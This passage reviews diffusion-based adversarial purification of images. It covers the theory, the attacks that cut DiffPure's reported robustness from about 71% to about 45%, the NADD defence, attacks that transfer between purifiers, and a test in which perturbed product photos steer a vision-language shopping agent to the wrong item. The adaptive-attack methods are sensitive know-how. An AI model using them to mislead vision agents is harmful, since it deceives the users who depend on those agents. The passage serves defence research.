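The clean and attacked populations can match even when every individual image is mislabelled. Suppose half of all inputs are 0 and belong to class A, the other half are 0.5 and belong to class B, and the attacker can move each input by 0.5. If the attacker swaps the two groups, the population doesn't change, so the KL divergence is zero even before the defender adds noise. But a classifier that labelled every clean input correctly now gets every input wrong. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that the theorem does not guarantee that a purified image belongs to the same class as the original.

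The theorem also shows that the divergence falls, but not by how much. By the data processing inequality, no operation applied identically to both populations can increase the divergence, including blurring, JPEG compression and replacing every image with a grey square. The formula for the rate at which the divergence falls is more specific, but using it requires the score of the adversarial population, which depends on the attack.

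For a single image and its adversarial version, the size is easy to calculate. After the forward step, both are Gaussians of equal width, and the formula for plain noise becomes

KL = α · ‖x − x′‖² / ( 2(1 − α) )

On a scale of −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by 16/255. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation can be 3.48 long. At t* = 0.1, the divergence is then about 52 nats, while the margin argument tolerates at most 0.5. (If the model worked with pixels from 0 to 1, the figure would be 13 nats, which is still far too high.)

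The length of this perturbation is about ten times the effective noise level, so the noise does not hide it. An ideal detector deciding which of the two images had been noised would be wrong about once in six million tries. Reducing the divergence to 0.5 nats would require a t* of about 0.5, where the effective noise level is 1.74 times the range from black to white.

A second theorem bounds the l2 distance between the clean and purified images, provided that the network's score estimates are bounded. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, so it is lowest at t* = 0, where the defence does nothing. At t* = 0.1 and 99% confidence, one of these terms alone is about 28, eight times the length of the perturbation. The theorem supports the advice of Nie and colleagues to keep t* small, but not the claim that purification brings an adversarial image closer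 to the clean one.

### What the denoiser adds

The denoiser most clearly improves accuracy on noisy images. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network needed retraining to handle a noise level of 0.12. DiffPure adds the equivalent of 0.17 and still reaches 89.0% accuracy with an ordinary classifier. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the diffusion model clearly replaces the retraining.

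Better accuracy under noise means a larger margin. The noise, the denoiser and the classifier together form one random classifier of the original image, so the margin inequality applies to the whole. It certifies perturbations of up to 0.17 times the margin on a scale of 0 to 1, but the budget of 8/255 allows a length of 1.74. (Carlini and others introduced the same combination of noise and denoiser at about the same time, for certified predictions.)

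The denoiser may also discard part of the perturbation, much as RandDisc does when it rounds a noisy pixel to the nearest colour. If the denoiser maps the noisy versions of a clean image and its adversarial copy to nearly the same image, the divergence after denoising could be far below 52 nats. Theorem 3.1 covers only the forward process, so evidence of whether this happens has to come from attacks.

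### From 71% to about 45%

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 test images, averaging 20 gradients per step. On CIFAR-10, they reported 70.6% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, against 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.9% with a ResNet-50 classifier, three points above the best rival. Its lead was larger against attacks that a rival had not trained for. When the attacker warped images instead of changing pixel values, DiffPure was 55.0% accurate, while a network trained against l-infinity attacks was 4.8% accurate.

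The weak point in these tests was the gradient calculation. The reverse process calls the network many times, and ordinary backpropagation takes too much memory because it has to store the results of every call. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and stores almost nothing. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it contains errors from the numerical solver.

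Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that they could backpropagate directly. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with theirs. AutoAttack left it at 63.6%, so the choice of attack mattered too. The accuracy of GDMP, another purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient. Their method saves each intermediate image and noise draw on the way forward, then recomputes one step at a time on the way back. *DiffAttack* (2023) had used a similar method with an extra loss on the intermediate images. These are the results for the same type of classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

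| Evaluation | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, fewer steps | 90.1% | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, fewer steps | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack* | Extra loss on intermediate images | 87.5% | 46.9% |
| Du and colleagues, one purified copy | Exact gradients | 89.0% | 45.7% |
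| Du and colleagues, average of 50 copies | Exact gradients | 93.3% | 42.8% |

For a larger classifier, *ADBM* (2024) reports a drop from the original 71.3% to 45.8% with full gradients, compared with the 51.1% that Lee and Kim had found. Several teams using different methods have now found figures between 43% and 47%, so better gradients alone are less likely to lower them much further. Du and colleagues found lower figures for a second type of diffusion model that works in discrete steps: 40.2% with one purified copy and 35.3% with 50.

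In these results, DiffPure is much less accurate than adversarial training, which reaches about 66% under PGD in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. DiffPure does better with small l2 budgets. With a budget of 0.5, it was 79.5% accurate under Lee and Kim's PGD attack, only two points below its accuracy under AutoAttack.

An attacker who is not bound by either norm can do much more damage. The DiffBreak attack (Kassis et al., 2025) makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of perceptual similarity. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a rival purifier, reports that this attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a DiffPure variant to 0.0%. This result is not directly comparable with the 43% to 47%, because the perturbations may exceed 8/255, but it shows that a denoiser leaves changes in place when they look like natural image content.

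### Randomness or purification

Nie and colleagues found that removing the fresh noise from the reverse steps reduced accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that a less random defence is easier to attack. Stronger attacks have since reduced the fully random version's accuracy to about 45%, so much of the 31-point gap probably came from poor gradients in the original attack on that version.

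*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) makes the strongest case that randomness makes diffusion purifiers robust. It tests them against an attacker who knows the random draws as well as the model, and finds that they then have little ability to remove perturbations. On this account, the purifiers are robust mainly because the random draws keep the attacker from finding the most effective direction for a perturbation, not because the clean and adversarial distributions move closer together.

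A real attacker does not know the random draws, so this result is evidence about where the robustness comes from, not how large it is. It partly conflicts with the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, in which a purifier with one fixed draw kept most of its accuracy under attack.

Noise could defend the classifier by making its predictions unpredictable or by changing the classifier itself, and the results for 50 averaged copies help to separate these two roles. Averaging makes the prediction nearly deterministic, so chance has little effect on whether an attack succeeds at test time. If the defence relied only on unpredictability, averaging should remove most of the robustness, but accuracy fell by only three points. More plausibly, noise changes the classifier itself. The average over many purified copies is a smoother function of the image than any single pass, and one perturbation has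 to work for most noise draws at once. This explanation agrees with the finding that the attack is much easier when the draws are known. It also makes the denoiser essential, because the average would be inaccurate without it.

Some of the measured robustness may still be an artefact. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that randomness raises suspicion of gradient masking, in which an attack fails only because its gradient is poor. *DiffAttack* found that purifiers with short diffusion times were more vulnerable, and attributed this partly to their gradients being easier to compute. If so, purifiers with longer diffusion times can appear more robust than they are.

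### Much stronger noise

NADD, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 to CIFAR-10 images, where DiffPure adds the equivalent of 0.34. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 16 is eight times the range from black to white. This much noise lowers the divergence between a noisy clean image and its noisy adversarial copy to about 0.02 nats, which is easily small enough for the margin argument to apply, but it also hides almost all of the image.

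NADD therefore uses the received image again. During the reverse steps, it pulls the emerging picture towards a target, the received image plus a random shift of limited length. This correction stops once the remaining noise falls to about 0.6, and the diffusion model finishes alone. The target contains the attacker's perturbation, so the figure of 0.02 nats does not limit the divergence of the final image. The perturbation mattered in the experiments, where accuracy under attack was close to zero when Nguyen and colleagues continued the correction to the end.

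With the early stop, NADD was 59.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure and 55.8% for a defence by Lee and Kim that purifies each image eight times. NADD's clean accuracy stayed at 90.2%. In tests of NADD, more forward noise improved robustness up to a level of 16 and hardly affected clean accuracy, as expected when the correction supplies the picture's content.

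On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.2% at 4/255 under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack had overstated the robustness of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 by 17 points. Nguyen and colleagues did use full gradients, which is practical because NADD needs fewer than 38 reverse steps. They leave attacks tailored to its correction step to future work. They also conjecture that stronger noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, a better estimate might remove part of the gain.

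### Weaknesses that purifiers share

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that adversarial examples made for one diffusion purifier usually work against others too. This is evidence against the idea that each purifier owes its robustness to its own unpredictable path. They ran PGD at a budget of 4/255, averaging five draws per step, through a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. They then tried the resulting images on eight other purifiers, all in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier.

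Ordinary PGD examples, made for the classifier alone, fooled the system with DiffPure only 6.0% of the time. Examples made through the simple purifier fooled it 63.6% of the time, without any access to DiffPure. The success rate against the eight purifiers ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% and averaged 79.5%. Wang and colleagues report 80.4% because they also include the undefended classifier. Examples made through a simple blur fooled the system with DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, so the attacker needs a substitute that resembles the real purifier.

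Wang and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image still respond to small changes after purification. The maps for different purifiers overlapped, and purification seldom restored the original response to a clean image but more often smoothed or redirected the change. Keeping the purifier secret therefore offers little protection when the attacker knows the classifier and can obtain a similar diffusion model.

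### A shopping agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of plain noise with diffusion purification. It tests an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. The agent receives a picture of a shop page with five products and has to choose the one the user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent pick that product instead.

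The perturbation budget was 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range. The changes were plainly visible, but people could still recognize the products. The grey-box attacker computed eight perturbations for each page on the undefended agent, and Lin and colleagues counted the one that worked best against each defence. Five were smooth, low-frequency patterns. The other three were built to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur, so the attacker had prepared for plain noise but not for a diffusion model. Without a defence, at least one perturbation succeeded on 43 of the 60 pages.

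The adaptive attacker knew the defence and ran PGD through it for 60 steps, with two noise draws per step and exact gradients through the denoiser. The square brackets give 95% intervals, and the clean cost is the accuracy lost on unattacked pages, in percentage points:

| Defence | Clean cost | Grey-box accuracy | Adaptive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 [0.3, 6.8] | 39.6% [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1% [5.0, 20.0] |
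| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 [1.0, 5.5] | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |
| Purification, fixed noise level | 4.0 [1.0, 7.5] | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8% [38.3, 63.3] |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5] | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger noise | 5.3 [1.5, 9.3] | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |

The fixed-level purifier diffuses the page to t = 0.2 and removes the noise in two steps. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the parts of the page to which the model responds most. Even with 60 pages, the intervals for plain noise and fixed-level purification do not overlap under either attacker.

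The two defences do not add the same amount of noise, however. Under the usual schedule, diffusion to t = 0.2 is equivalent to plain noise of about 92/255, nearly six times the 16/255 in the table. Lin and colleagues tested other levels against the grey-box attacker, and converting their diffusion times in this way gives a fairer comparison:

| Defence | Equivalent plain noise | Clean cost | Grey-box accuracy |
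|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0% [19.2, 40.8] |
| Plain noise | 24/255 | 4.0 | 48.3% [35.0, 61.7] |
| Plain noise | 32/255 | 6.5 | 48.3% [35.0, 61.7] |
| Purification, t = 0.025 | 12/255 | 0.4 | 27.1% [17.1, 37.9] |
| Purification, t = 0.1 | 43/255 | 1.0 | 51.7% [38.3, 65.0] |
| Purification, t = 0.2 | 92/255 | 4.0 | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] |
| Purification, t = 0.3 | 157/255 | 7.0 | 88.3% [80.0, 95.0] |
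| Purification, t = 0.4 | 259/255 | 15.5 | 81.7% [71.7, 91.7] |

At similar noise levels, plain noise and purification were about equally robust. But for the same four-point loss of accuracy on clean pages, the denoiser let purification use almost four times as much noise as the plain defence, and accuracy under attack was 85.0% instead of 48.3%. Beyond t = 0.3, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness stopped improving. Lin and colleagues likewise attribute the robustness to the overall noise level, since purifiers gained nothing from estimating the attack's location or strength from the page.

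Overlap between the input distributions cannot explain these results. Each photo has 92,928 pixel values, so an attack that uses the full budget gives a divergence of about 23,000 nats at t = 0.2 and 743,000 nats with plain noise of 16/255.

Purification's advantage held on new data, at least against the grey-box attacker. On 273 further pages, fixed-level purification kept 79.5% [74.4, 84.2], while the best of three low-compute defences, one of which was plain noise of 8/255, kept 44.0%. With an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only the three hardened perturbations, purification kept 78.3% and plain noise of 16/255 kept 28.3%.

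Lin and colleagues caution that the purifiers' adaptive accuracies are upper bounds. In a separate check on 20 pages, they extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, a change of −15.0 points [−30.0, −2.5], while Divide-and-Conquer lost 2.5 points. Because the check began from a much higher accuracy than the main test, the 15 points cannot be subtracted directly from the 50.8%, but the true figure is probably lower than 50.8%. Averaging eight noise draws per step instead of two made no difference to the fixed-level purifier, which suggests that the attack had been limited by its number of steps rather than its number of draws.
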